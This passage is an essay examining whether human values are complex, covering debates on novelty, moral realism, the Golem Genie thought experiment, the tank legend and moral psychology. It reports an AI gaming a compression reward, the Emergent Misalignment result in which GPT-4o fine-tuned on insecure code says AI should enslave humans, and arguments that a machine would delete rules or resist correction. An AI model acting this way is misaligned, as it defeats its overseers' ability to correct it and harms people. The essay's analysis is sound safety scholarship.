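The article also qualifies its claim in a way that moves it away from algorithmic complexity in the strict sense. A short program might exist that simulates whole evolutionary histories until it finds a species much like ours, then reads off what that species values. Strictly speaking, human values would then have low complexity. The article excludes such a program because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. The remaining claim is that no short specification that people could find, trust and acceptably run would work. This is vaguer than a claim about the shortest program, but more relevant to a designer.

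The article also makes a general argument against all simplifications, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, because there are fewer short descriptions than strings. The article says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be compressed to 990 bytes, which greatly understates the case. That is roughly the proportion that can be shortened by 10 bits. Fewer than one in 10<sup>23</sup> can be shortened by 10 bytes, which is 80 bits.

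However, the calculation applies to strings picked at random. Ordinary English text compresses to less than half its length, and a very short program can generate the first thousand bytes of pi. Human values come from natural selection, upbringing and culture, all of which leave patterns. The counting argument gives a reason to doubt any particular simplification before examining it, but it does not show how much structure human values have.

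### Boredom

Yudkowsky gave novelty more attention than any other item on Frankena's list. In the long version of his 2011 paper, he returned to his argument from *Value is Fragile* that an efficient agent explores only as far as exploring is useful, so intelligence does not by itself bring a taste for novelty.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 days to fill. Each new activity is worth between 0 and 100 points a day, with every value equally likely, and is worth the same each time the agent repeats it. After 30 days, the best activity the agent has found is worth 97. Trying something new on day 31 would earn 50 points on average, a loss of 47. There is a 3 percent chance that the new activity is better, and if it is, the average improvement is 1.5 points a day. The expected gain is therefore 0.045 points a day over the 969 days after that, or about 44 points in total. This is less than the expected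 loss, so the agent repeats its best activity for the remaining 970 days. If its best activity had been worth only 90, the expected gain would have been about 480 points against a loss of 40, and the agent would have kept looking.

A longer life makes the repetition worse, because under these assumptions the time spent exploring grows roughly with the square root of the time available. An agent with a million days would explore for about a thousand of them and repeat itself for the rest.

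Most people would not live like that, because the activity would stop being worth 97 to them. They would do the same arithmetic, but an activity's score would fall each time they repeated it. A cleverer agent would find good activities sooner, but whether its scores fell with repetition would depend on what it valued.

The most persistent objector, a commenter called Tim Tyler, thought that purely instrumental boredom would be enough. He argued that getting stuck often keeps agents from reaching their goals, so any well-designed agent will avoid it. An agent that mines gold will not tire of digging holes, but it will drop unproductive lines of research. Tyler said that Yudkowsky's example produces repetition only because the agent has exhausted its options, and that exhausting the options in a galaxy would take a long time. Just learning how to expand through it would require enormous experiments.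 Another commenter added that fruit flies and the coast guard use similar search patterns because those patterns are mathematically efficient, so a superintelligence should have better boredom than ours.

This is partly right. The worked example assumes an unchanging world. If the value of activities changed over time, the agent would have to keep sampling them, and a future with such agents might be busy and inventive for a very long time. But the agent would be inventive only in pursuing its goal. A paperclip maximiser would devise new ways of making paperclips as long as the search was worthwhile, and it would not invent music unless music helped. Tyler also conceded that human boredom is only partly instrumental, and Yudkowsky was worried about losing the part that is not.

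An obvious repair is to add novelty to the machine's goal, which requires someone to define novelty. Yudkowsky pointed out that people do not get bored with breathing or with obeying the same laws of physics every day, but would get bored with playing one level of a video game forever, even if a few pixels changed colour each time. His best attempt at a definition was that an activity stays fresh while it teaches us something new, but he immediately noticed that this fails for breathing.

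At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the editors of the AGI-11 proceedings, had proposed a formula that rewards an AI for improvements in how well it can compress what it observes. He thought this would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that it would lead the AI to build a box that encrypts long strings of zeros with a random key and then reveals the key. The encrypted strings look like noise until the key is revealed, at which point they compress to almost nothing, so the AI can collect the reward as often as it likes. The exchange is good evidence that one elegant definition of novelty misses what people mean by the word, but weaker evidence about definitions nobody has tried.

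### Wei Dai's doubts

In July 2011, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who took part in many of these discussions, asked how anyone could know that value is complex. He argued that the answer depends on what it means to want something. If people want what they would endorse after long reflection, then nobody yet knows what they want or how long a description of it would be. He accepted that he would not yet give a powerful AI any simple goal, but he might settle on one after more thought.

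Another contributor gave a smaller example, arguing that an AI that makes a cheeseburger on request, without killing the neighbour's dog for meat, surely needs to know a lot about people. Dai was not convinced, because one could give it a goal that penalises anything of consequence crossing a geographical boundary, except a cheeseburger. He also thought that failing to find a simple solution was only weak evidence that none existed, because the number of goals short enough to write by hand is enormous.

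The most direct reply was that brains hold a vast amount of accidental detail, and it would be very surprising if all of it could be summarized simply. The contributor who made this reply compared such a outcome to finding all the air in a room gathered in one corner. Dai answered that at least some of the detail is surely irrelevant to what people value. Involuntary cursing does not show that a person with Tourette's syndrome values cursing, and being prone to gambling addiction is not one of a person's ideals. Dai thought someone would have to show that a substantial part of the complexity survives reflection, even for people who would gladly discard it.

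Dai was right about where the burden of proof lies. The comparison with air in a room works for the brain's wiring, but reflection discards things, and nobody has measured how much it would leave. Still, his doubt offers little comfort to someone building a machine soon. A reader of the longer LessWrong article similarly observed that even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds, they would not be ready to commit irrevocably to a written definition of that wish. The reply was that complexity matters for modest requests too. If it is hard to get a machine to paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxies with pink cars, even a project that postpones every question about humanity's long-term future has a problem.

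Dai had raised a separate doubt the year before, in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. He accepted that human values are complex but asked whether the resulting future must be complex too. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a far stronger desire to fill the universe with matter that feels intense pleasure and does nothing else. While the alien cannot fulfill this desire, it behaves much like us. If it gives its values to a superintelligence, the future will be very simple, even though those values are more complex than ours.

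We may resemble the alien more than we think, because most human values stop growing once people have enough. Suppose one planet's resources can fully satisfy nine of a person's values, each worth one point, while a tenth value is worth one point for every planet devoted to it. With a billion planets, a machine given only the tenth value would score a billion points, and the other nine values could add at most nine. Designers could write down the few values that keep growing with resources and ignore the rest.

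This argument would seriously weaken the warning about simple goals, but it works only if values are added together, as Dai himself noted. If they are multiplied, a zero on any one of the nine makes the total zero, despite the billion. Multiplying seems right for Yudkowsky's example of great discoveries with no one conscious to enjoy them, and for many of Moore's organic unities. Other cases look more like addition, since a world without adventure stories still seems to have most of what makes ours worth living in.

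### The case for a simple good

In the comments on Dai's 2010 post, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defended a view that most participants had dismissed. He observed that belief in complex value goes naturally with moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think and feel. If value depends on human psychology, it can be just as untidy. Moral realism goes just as naturally with simple value, because if there are moral facts to discover, the usual reasons for preferring simple theories apply to them. Natural selection explains why our desires are a jumble, but gives no reason to expect the moral truth to be one. Frankena's eighteen groups might then be like the motions of the planets, which looked irregular until someone found the law behind them.

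Ord thought that amateurs were not justified in giving moral realism almost no chance of being true. In the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 56.3 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7 percent towards anti-realism. Carl Shulman, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, replied that realism's lead was smaller among specialists in the relevant field, at 42.5 to 38.2 percent. He also thought that religious belief explained much of the support for realism, since 87 percent of philosophers of religion were realists, while 55 percent of philosophers of biology were anti-realists.

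The figures show that the participants were overconfident about anti-realism. They are much less useful on simplicity, which the survey did not cover. Moore and Ross were firm realists, but they were also pluralists, and Ross explicitly warned against sacrificing the facts for simplicity. A realist has to argue separately that there is a single principle, and usually does so by naming it.

In the same Springer volume as Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter, the British philosopher David Pearce holds that the scale from agony to bliss is the measure of value and is built into experience itself. On his view, a person in agony doesn't need a theory or a culture to learn that agony is bad, and the other items on Frankena's list matter because of how it feels to have or lack them. Frankena's condition that someone must experience a good gives Pearce some support, though Frankena would have counted excellence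 as well as enjoyment.

Pearce's future is also less bleak than the one critics of hedonism usually describe. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) predicts that people will edit their own genes to raise their normal level of happiness, and that "a rich hedonic tone" will accompany whatever new kinds of experience they invent. They would keep their friends, projects and curiosity and enjoy them more. This picture is attractive, and it weakens objections based on examples in which happiness replaces everything else.

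It does not remove all of it, because the variety in Pearce's future depends on people who still want varied lives. An agent that valued only the level of pleasure would have no reason to keep the variety if uniform bliss took fewer resources to produce. Pearce could accept that outcome as good, but he could not then use the variety as an argument for his theory.

Pearce's position also doesn't help anyone who wants a short program. He thinks that digital computers have no experiences and that researchers have no idea how to program any kind of feeling. If he is right, a designer who accepts hedonism has to define only pleasure instead of eighteen items, but still cannot define it in code.

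### A common core in language models

LessWrong's contributors had a further reason to expect that moral training would not generalise. They argued that finding out facts has a simple core. Natural selection shaped humans to answer questions such as where to find fruit and which snakes are poisonous, and the same abilities later worked for general relativity. They thought that value had no such core, so an AI that behaved well on three kinds of problem might fail on a fourth that depended on something the others had not involved.

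*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, reports an experiment that bears directly on this. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user computer code with security holes and does not mention them. None of the examples concerned ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did so.

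The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but had the user explain that they needed it for a computer security class. That model did not start to behave badly in other ways. Since the code was identical, it was something about deceiving or harming the user that spread in the other model.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted the result, and called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He reasoned that if writing bad code makes a model malicious in general, then training has tied many good things together inside it. Later work by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues strengthened this reading. They trained models on other narrow kinds of bad advice, such as harmful medical advice, and found much the same internal direction in each (a list of numbers that describes one way a model's internal state can vary). Removing the direction found in one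 model greatly reduced the bad behaviour of others.

This counts against the prediction that moral behaviour would consist of unconnected parts. It also counts against an alternative explanation from LessWrong contributors, that an AI gives correct moral answers to unfamiliar questions because it says whatever makes its programmers trust it. Programmers would not trust a model more for recommending that humanity be enslaved.

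The result barely affects the claim about length. In a model of 14 billion parameters, the size that Soligo and colleagues mainly studied, the direction consists of about five thousand numbers, but these are meaningless without the model's parameters, which it learned from a huge quantity of human writing. The experiments suggest that something like "good" is easy to locate in a system that has absorbed what people have written about it, not that anyone could write it down from scratch.

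It is also uncertain what the direction represents. Human writing contains many villains who are bad in several ways at once, so the training may have taught the model to play that kind of character. A model can recognise a villain without accurately representing what makes a future worth wanting. The direction separates helpful answers from malicious ones, but the hard cases in the 2011 argument involve bad results without malice, such as a machine that fills the galaxy with contented brains or repeats one excellent day forever. Betley and colleagues asked their models questions and read the answers. Testing the older worry would require letting a powerful optimiser search for whatever scores highest along the "good" direction, and then seeing whether people would want it.

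## Testing moral theories on an all-powerful machine

Testing a proposed definition of "good" would require letting a powerful optimiser pursue it and seeing whether people wanted the result. Muehlhauser and Helm did this as a thought experiment. For each of several moral theories, they asked what an enormously powerful machine would do to the world if it had that theory as its goal.

### Why "superoptimizer"

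Muehlhauser and Helm first dropped the word "superintelligence", because ordinary people associate intelligence with being creative, energetic and careful, and tend not to think of intelligent people as dishonest or unreliable. The details vary between cultures (Chinese people tend to include modesty and perseverance), but the associations are overwhelmingly positive. Muehlhauser and Helm partly blamed the affect heuristic, the habit of judging things by how we feel about them. People like intelligence, so they assume that whoever has it has other good qualities too. AI researchers can make the same mistake. J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines may turn out more moral than we are, citing the fact that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that this correlation might be due to features of human brains and societies that a machine need not share.

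Their replacement, "machine superoptimizer", means a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. It need not be honest, open to moral argument or even conscious. If its goal were to maximise the number of paperclips, it would not stop after making a certain number.

The new term keeps readers from assuming that a clever machine will be kind, but the paperclip example also includes a goal that is never finished. The definition does not require such a goal, since a machine can be very good at reaching goals that it can finish. Almost all the disasters below come from goals of the form "as much as possible" or "as little as possible", and those goals come from the moral theories, not from the machine's ability.

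### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm thought that moral theories keep running into counterexamples, as definitions of knowledge do. Philosophers had long defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and every definition since has run into new ones. In ethics, if only pleasure matters, people ought to plug themselves into a machine that stimulates it. A strict theory of duty might forbid someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch from stopping to save the victim of a car crash.

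These results do little harm while nobody follows the theories strictly, but the chapter's main thought experiment involves a being that would. An unstoppably powerful genie appears and says that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready that covers every possible situation, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. The chapter calls it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

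They traced the danger to two properties of the genie. *Superpower* means it can reshape reality, and so achieves its goals with efficient methods that nobody expected. *Literalness* means it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, and lacks the common sense people use to fill in the rest.

The genie has a third property, which the paper describes but does not list. It never accepts a change to its instructions. An equally powerful and literal genie that came back every morning for new orders would still be dangerous, but its owner could at least tell it to stop.

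### What goes wrong with each theory

Hedonistic utilitarians think that the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure. A programmer would have to define pleasure for the machine, and Muehlhauser and Helm tried two definitions. The first came from neuroscientists who held that pleasure is a gloss that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine with this definition could apply the maximum gloss to everything people feel, or rebuild their brains so that they felt it while lying motionless on the ground. The definition is mistaken because it leaves out what people are enjoying, so the machine can choose whichever experience is easiest to supply.

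The other definition counts anything that works as a reward signal, in a brain or in a computer. The mistake is that it does not require a human being, so the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each raising its reward signal to the highest number it can.

They concluded from our dislike of such worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value. The example of the people lying on the ground supports this conclusion better than the example of the digital minds. A hedonist can say that a number in a computer may not feel like anything, so the programmer chose a bad definition. But the people on the ground really are enjoying themselves, so a hedonist who objects to their situation has to find something wrong with it other than a lack of pleasure.

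Negative utilitarians want to minimise suffering. For a machine with this goal, the obvious plan is to kill everyone painlessly. A better definition of suffering would not help, because an empty world contains no more suffering than a world of perfectly contented people and is much easier to maintain. A programmer could add a rule against killing, but the machine could then prevent all births, and humanity would still die out.

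Under the next theory, what matters is satisfying people's desires, meaning that what they want really happens. A machine can achieve this by changing the world to fit the desires or by changing the desires to fit the world, and the theory allows either. Muehlhauser and Helm gave two reasons why the machine might change the desires. One person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no possible world satisfies them all. Different people's desires also conflict. If two runners both want to win a race, the machine can satisfy only one of them, but if it rewires the slower runner to want second place, it can satisfy both. By the theory's standard, it would do even better to make everyone want only to lie on the ground.

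Some machine ethicists proposed giving machines rules instead. The familiar problems are that rules can conflict, fail to cover a situation, or forbid every available action, including doing nothing. Muehlhauser and Helm thought a superoptimizer would make matters worse, and they considered two places where a programmer could put the rules.

If the rules are a separate check on the machine's actions, outside its goals, then its goals give it no reason to keep them, and it would treat them as obstacles. It could delete the code that contains them or build a second machine without them. If the rules are part of its goals, the machine has a reason to follow them, but someone has to define their terms. A rule against harming humans needs a definition of "harm", and defining it as pain in the nervous system brings back the problems with defining pleasure.

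The argument about outside rules is strong, provided the machine can change its own code or build other machines. The argument about inside rules is much weaker. It shows that "harm" is hard to define exactly, but a rough definition could still exclude killing everyone or operating on their brains without permission. To show that a rough definition would fail badly, Muehlhauser and Helm needed an example of a disastrous plan that satisfied a reasonable one, and they did not give one.

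Finally, a machine might learn moral principles from particular cases. I. J. Good suggested in 1982 giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and letting it work out a general theory. Language models now learn partly from this kind of material. Muehlhauser and Helm thought Good's method was unsafe because the machine might pick up a coincidental pattern in the cases, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces, and because it would create situations unlike any of those cases. They illustrated the first danger with a story about tanks.

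### The story of the tanks

This was the army story that Yudkowsky had used against Hibbard, as told by the AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. In their version, the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network learned to recognise shadows. It also succeeded on pictures left out of its training, and the researchers discovered the mistake only when it failed on a new batch.

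Muehlhauser and Helm cited a 1992 article by the Dreyfus brothers but quoted the wording of Hubert Dreyfus's book from the same year. Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that the article calls the tank story a "legend" and that the book leaves that word out. Yudkowsky, writing in the same volume as Muehlhauser and Helm, edited by Eden and colleagues, told the story with the weather reversed, so that the tanks appeared on cloudy days.

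The writer Gwern Branwen collected about twenty versions of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original source for any of them. In some, the network had to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. It instead learned to recognize the weather, the time of day, or a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed.

The most likely origin of the story is a question from an audience member. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, which appears in the LessWrong thread *Machine Learning and Unintended Consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin said the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network trained to detect tanks. At the end, he said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one. He suggested that the network might only have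 learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not say that anyone had checked this.

Laveen Kanal and a colleague worked on a real project of this kind in the early 1960s, recognising tanks in aerial photographs for the Army. Kanal later recalled that their method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. They processed the images in a way that removed differences in overall brightness. Branwen suggested that Fredkin had been listening to a talk about this project, and that people who repeated his question turned it into a discovery. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than the story does.

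The tank story describes a real problem, although the documented cases are less dramatic. In one that Branwen cites, researchers trained a program to recognise cars in one collection of photographs, and its accuracy fell from 57 to 36 percent when they tested it on another. It had learned some peculiarities of the first collection, but also something about cars. A machine that learned ethics from cases might similarly get much of it right. Whether that would be good enough depends on how fragile human values are, about which the tank story provides no evidence.

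Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that a machine's goals must be explicit to be safe. This does not fit well with the rest of their chapter. They had just rejected several explicit goals, and the approach they then recommended relies on using evidence about people's brains and behaviour to learn what they want.

### How far the examples reach

Muehlhauser and Helm called these cases intuition pumps, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for thought experiments designed to prompt an intuitive judgement. They admitted that they could not show that every moral theory would fail, and named over a dozen that they had no room to consider, including rule utilitarianism, virtue theories, contractarian theories and Ross's list of duties. They asked readers to apply the "machine superoptimizer test" to these themselves, keeping in mind the machine's superpower and literalness.

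This test works much better on some moral theories than on others. Utilitarians rank outcomes, so "bring about the best outcome you can" is a natural instruction for a machine to follow. Many theories of duty instead tell each person what not to do. Someone who believes in keeping promises does not usually believe in maximising the number of kept promises in the universe, which might mean forcing billions of people to make trivial promises and keep them. A machine that enforced promise-keeping everywhere would be following a different theory. A machine that simply kept its own promises and never used people merely as means might do very little, which would be disappointing but not disastrous. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that they expected a Kantian machine to fail because of its literalness and superpower, but they did not describe how.

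### Danaher's reconstruction

The philosopher John Danaher wrote a detailed analysis of the chapter in 2013, in two posts carried by the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He thought that the genie was a clever device, partly because its threat to adopt the first theory it hears puts the reader in the position of someone worried about a careless or malicious AI developer. But he also thought that thought experiments can encourage sloppy reasoning, so he set out what he called the Doomsday Argument in steps:

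1. If something is vastly more powerful than we are and its goals undermine ours, we are probably doomed.
2. Any superintelligent machine we create will probably be vastly more powerful than we are.
3. Its goals will probably undermine ours.
4. Therefore, if we create a superintelligent machine, we are probably doomed.

More recently, John Hawthorne and his co-authors analysed a shorter argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and, if they do, will destroy humanity. Danaher's version is more useful here because it has a separate step about the machine's goals, and any claim about the complexity of human values has to bear on that step.

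The chapter's opponent argues that the machine's goals won't undermine ours because we can simply program it to want what we want. Danaher pointed out that "we" is ambiguous, since many people have violent or self-destructive goals. He therefore gave the opponent a better position, that programmers could fairly easily give the machine the best available moral values or rules, and that such a machine would not be unfriendly.

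On his reading, Muehlhauser and Helm attacked both parts of this. They discussed utilitarianism and rules to show that even the best available moral theory has at least one disastrous implication when followed strictly, and that a superintelligent machine would probably bring it about. They discussed learning from cases to show that programmers cannot easily get the right values into a machine.

Danaher did not know enough about programming to say whether the assumption of literalness was credible. He mentioned the critic Alexander Kruel, whose work suggested to him that developers would stop working on a system once it began to follow its rules in bizarre ways. He did not think moral dilemmas were a serious problem for rules, because a true dilemma has no right option, so a machine that picks either one has not made a mistake. He was also unsure whether engineers could overcome the problem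 in the tank story.

Philosophers often treat a moral theory as a failure if it gives the wrong answer in even one possible case, however strange. Danaher asked whether people who worry about AI were right to use such a high standard, when critics found their examples fanciful. He sketched one defence, that a sufficiently powerful machine might eventually bring about every physically possible situation, but left the question open.

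A better defence of the test is that a maximising machine looks for the situation its goal ranks highest. The usual counterexamples in ethics, such as a promise that conflicts with saving a life, may arise rarely or never. But a world of people lying on the ground in bliss is close to the best possible outcome according to the theory, so the machine would aim directly for it. A theory could therefore be wrong about many ordinary choices and still be safe, as long as people would be happy with the outcome it ranks first.

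### Whether to trust the intuition

Muehlhauser and Helm took the merry-go-round image from Weatherson's (2003) *What Good are Counterexamples?*, which drew a very different conclusion. Weatherson argued that when a theory clashes with an intuition, we should sometimes reject the intuition. For thousands of years, for example, many people found slavery acceptable. He thought that counterexamples count against a theory, but that a simple and systematic theory can survive some of them. He observed that philosophers already accept this in ethics, where people rarely treat an unpleasant implication as immediately refuting utilitarianism. He also noted that many people give less weight to more fantastic counterexamples, and a universe full of tiny minds is an extremely fantastic one.

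The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued that a counterexample shows only that either the theory is false or our intuitions about such cases are unreliable. These intuitions are also not universal. One commenter on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the version of his critique that Loosemore wrote for LessWrong, knew people who would gladly have their own brains wired for constant pleasure and would vote for politicians who promised to fund the research. The commenter disagreed with them but knew of no argument that reliably changed their minds.

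Muehlhauser and Helm have a good reply, because unlike Weatherson, they were asking which theory would produce "a universe we want". If nearly everyone is horrified by an outcome, that is good evidence that they do not want it, even if it may not prove the outcome is bad. Even Weatherson allowed that strong intuitions count for more than weak ones, and that a theory which contradicts almost all intuitions is false.

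Later in the chapter, however, Muehlhauser and Helm argued that people often do not know what they want, and that a machine should follow what people would want after reflection. This weakens the reply, because a hedonist can answer that we would no longer be horrified after reflection. The thought experiments do not rule this out, so they only moderately support the claim that human values are complex. They much more strongly support the practical conclusion that even someone who thinks hedonism is 80 percent likely to be true should not give it to a genie that will never accept another instruction.

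### Machines that accept correction

The genie's refusal to accept new instructions is also the most doubtful part of the comparison with real machines. A participant in the discussion of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* recalled that the mathematician George Dantzig tried to have a computer design his diet. The program recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. This was an excellent solution to the problem as Dantzig had written it, and his wife Anne could laugh it off. The participant worried that computers increasingly act before anyone has time to check their plans, as in high-frequency trading.

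Loosemore wanted to keep someone in Anne's position. He suggested that a machine should check whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them, and should consult a sample of people before doing anything forceful. Another participant replied that the hard part is getting the machine to use the right concept of force. The machine's concepts may be hard for people to understand, and its concept of force might match ours on every example the programmers tried but not include psychological manipulation. Loosemore thought that a swarm-relaxation system would automatically connect manipulation with deception and harm. He did not publish enough of his design for anyone to test this.

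Muehlhauser and Helm have a stronger reply in their argument about outside rules. A machine that protects its present goal, as Yudkowsky expected, would resist correction just as it would get around a rule. Designers would therefore have to give the machine goals that make it willing to be corrected from the start, and none of the theories in the chapter includes that willingness.

That is a serious difficulty, but a different one from writing down everything people value. If designers could solve it, they could start with a crude theory, watch for the failures that Muehlhauser and Helm described, and revise the theory when one appeared.

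## Evidence from psychology and the neuroscience of valuation

Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that cognitive science would support their claim that human values are complex and hard to specify more strongly than thought experiments about genies, which show how people react to an imagined outcome. The fifth section of their chapter covers research on how well people know their own motives, what sways their moral judgements, and how brains assign value to options. It fills less than three pages and gives most experiments a sentence or less, so its argument depends heavily on whether the original papers support the conclusions the chapter draws from them.

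The section concludes that human values, as the brain encodes them, are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify". Values can be difficult to specify because people may not know what they want, or may want opposite things on different days. Complexity of value refers only to a third reason, which is that people may want so many things, in such detail, that a full description would be very long.

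### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph face down across the table and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

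The researchers dropped two people who had seen through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these, or 13 percent, when they happened. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped photographs. Even on the most generous count, participants had noticed no more than 26 percent of the swaps. They did no better when the two women looked very different. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84 percent said they would have spotted such a swap if someone had tried it on them.

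The chapter's summary of this experiment wrongly describes the participants as male, although 70 of the 120 were women. This mistake is harmless, since men and women noticed the swaps about equally often. The summary also wrongly says that very few subjects noticed. The low figures are rates per swap, and each person had several chances to notice one. In an earlier computer version with five swaps, 13 of 22 people noticed at least one.

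A third mistake concerns the chapter's main example. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that people invented reasons such as liking a woman's smile when they had chosen a solemn-faced woman. But Johansson and colleagues describe a remark about a smile as an unquestionable case of truthful report. A participant holding the photograph of the solemn woman said that the woman had smiled, which was true of the face the participant had originally picked. Their example of an invented reason is someone who chose a blonde woman and then claimed to have chosen her for her dark hair.

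The main finding holds after these corrections. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of swapped choices and explanations of genuine ones. The researchers remarked that, on a radical reading, this casts suspicion on the explanations of genuine choices too, because they resemble the made-up ones.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented the effect as a way to continue the work of Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose 1977 article argued that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. The effect later appeared outside the original experiment, when experimenters swapped food and drink samples and people noticed at most half of the swaps, even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*,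 many participants in such studies fail to notice changes to their stated preferences, even when the experimenters take account of attention and engagement.

The implications for values are less clear. Johansson and colleagues had roughly matched the two faces in each pair for attractiveness, so many participants may have had hardly any preference between them. Someone who is nearly indifferent loses little by forgetting which face they chose. The researchers also thought that most people would have caught the swaps immediately if they had known to look for them, and did not doubt that people can form very specific intentions. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that someone who values freedom could be given its opposite and then explain why they had wanted it.

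### The talking hemisphere

The chapter's second piece of evidence comes from the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who studied patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When experimenters showed the command "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere alone, he got up and walked away. They asked him why, and he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. He gave this answer using his left hemisphere, which had not received the command. Gazzaniga attributed such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that makes up reasons for what a person does.

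In both experiments the researchers hid the real cause of a person's behaviour and then asked the person to name it. The left hemisphere could not have known about the command. The results show convincingly that people who lack the true reason will give a plausible one without any sense of guessing. The experiments do not measure how often people are wrong when nobody has hidden the cause. Muehlhauser and Helm went much further, writing that our knowledge of our own desires is just like our knowledge of other people's, "inferred and often wrong".

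In a footnote, they quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote in 1984 that people like to think they know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it. He thought this picture was too simple because the goals themselves are ambiguous. The participants with the photographs may be an example. If someone had no settled preference between two faces, there was no hidden preference for the experimenters, or even a perfect brain scan, to find. Better instruments might help a designer find hidden values, but if the values are unsettled, the designer would have to make a decision that the person has not yet made.

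### Bad smells and clean hands

Muehlhauser and Helm argued that people are just as ignorant about their moral judgements. They wrote that the presence of freshly baked bread, an amount of novelty fart spray too small to notice consciously, and whether people feel clean all significantly change these judgements.

The claim about bread appears to rely on a 1994 article by Robert Baron and Jill Thomley. Judging by its title, the article is about the effects of pleasant fragrances on "task performance and helping". People may well be more helpful near a bakery, but that change in behaviour does not show that they change their minds about right and wrong.

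The spray comes from the first of four experiments by Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*. Participants judged the morality of four acts, including sex between first cousins, in a room with no added smell, a mild stink or a strong one. On a seven-point scale where lower numbers mean harsher judgements, May (2014), in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, gives average ratings of 3.75 without the smell, 3.15 with the mild stink and 3.18 with the strong one. Both stinks made judgements about 0.6 points harsher. Nothing in the design suggests that only the subconscious could detect the smell.

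May pointed out that the effect was less consistent than the averages suggest. The mild stink made a statistically significant difference to judgements of two of the four acts, and the strong stink to only one. In the other three experiments, which used a filthy desk, a disgusting memory and a film clip of a revolting toilet, the effect appeared only among people who paid unusually close attention to their own bodily sensations. Disgust may affect moral judgement about as much as a change of font does, judging by another experiment that May used for comparison. In that experiment, people judged an act on a ten-point scale after reading about three others, and the average rating was 7.54 when the text had just become easier to read and 8.70 when it had just become harder.

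Even this may overstate the effect of disgust. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 studies, many of them unpublished, in which experimenters made people feel disgust for a reason unrelated to the act they were judging. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which explains about 0.3 percent of the variation between people's answers. The average effect was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, where it was indistinguishable from zero.

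A gap like that usually means that researchers don't publish disappointing results. One sign is that small studies with big effects outnumber small studies with effects near zero. A standard correction estimates how many results are missing and fills them in. When Landy and Goodwin applied it to the published studies, it added ten results and lowered the average effect to −0.01. They thought even 0.11 was an upper limit, because a participant seated at a greasy desk may judge harshly out of annoyance with the experimenter.

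They did find a larger effect in studies that used smells and tastes, so the original result may be partly right. However, they also reported that another team had found no effect using fart spray. The cleanliness research has had similar problems. A well-known experiment had found that people who washed their hands after watching a disgusting film judged others more leniently. When other researchers repeated it with enough participants to have a 99 percent chance of detecting the effect, they found no difference. The chapter cites a different cleanliness study, but May says the two reported similar findings and share the same weaknesses.

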